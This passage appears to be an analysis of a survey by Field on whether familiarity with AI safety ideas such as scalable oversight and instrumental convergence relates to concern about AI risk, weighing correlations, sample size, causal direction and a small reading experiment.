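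The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety ideas. One such idea is scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the participants who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links between familiarity and belief were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip example, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

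Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, learning the arguments makes people more worried, and safety researchers' higher estimates deserve extra weight. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who think the danger is science fiction. There may also be a common cause, since a person who joins a group of safety researchers for any reason will probably pick up both its vocabulary and its worries.

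The responses from safety researchers in Field's survey can't resolve the question. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which he ran the survey, and there were probably only seven of them, since their average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh. A handful of people who knew all the terms and were very concerned could account for much of a correlation as weak as −0.23.

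The survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because just 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

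AI Impacts found a similar result on a larger scale. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This is also what both readings would predict. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to question people before they learn about AI safety and again some years later, including those who lose interest and leave.
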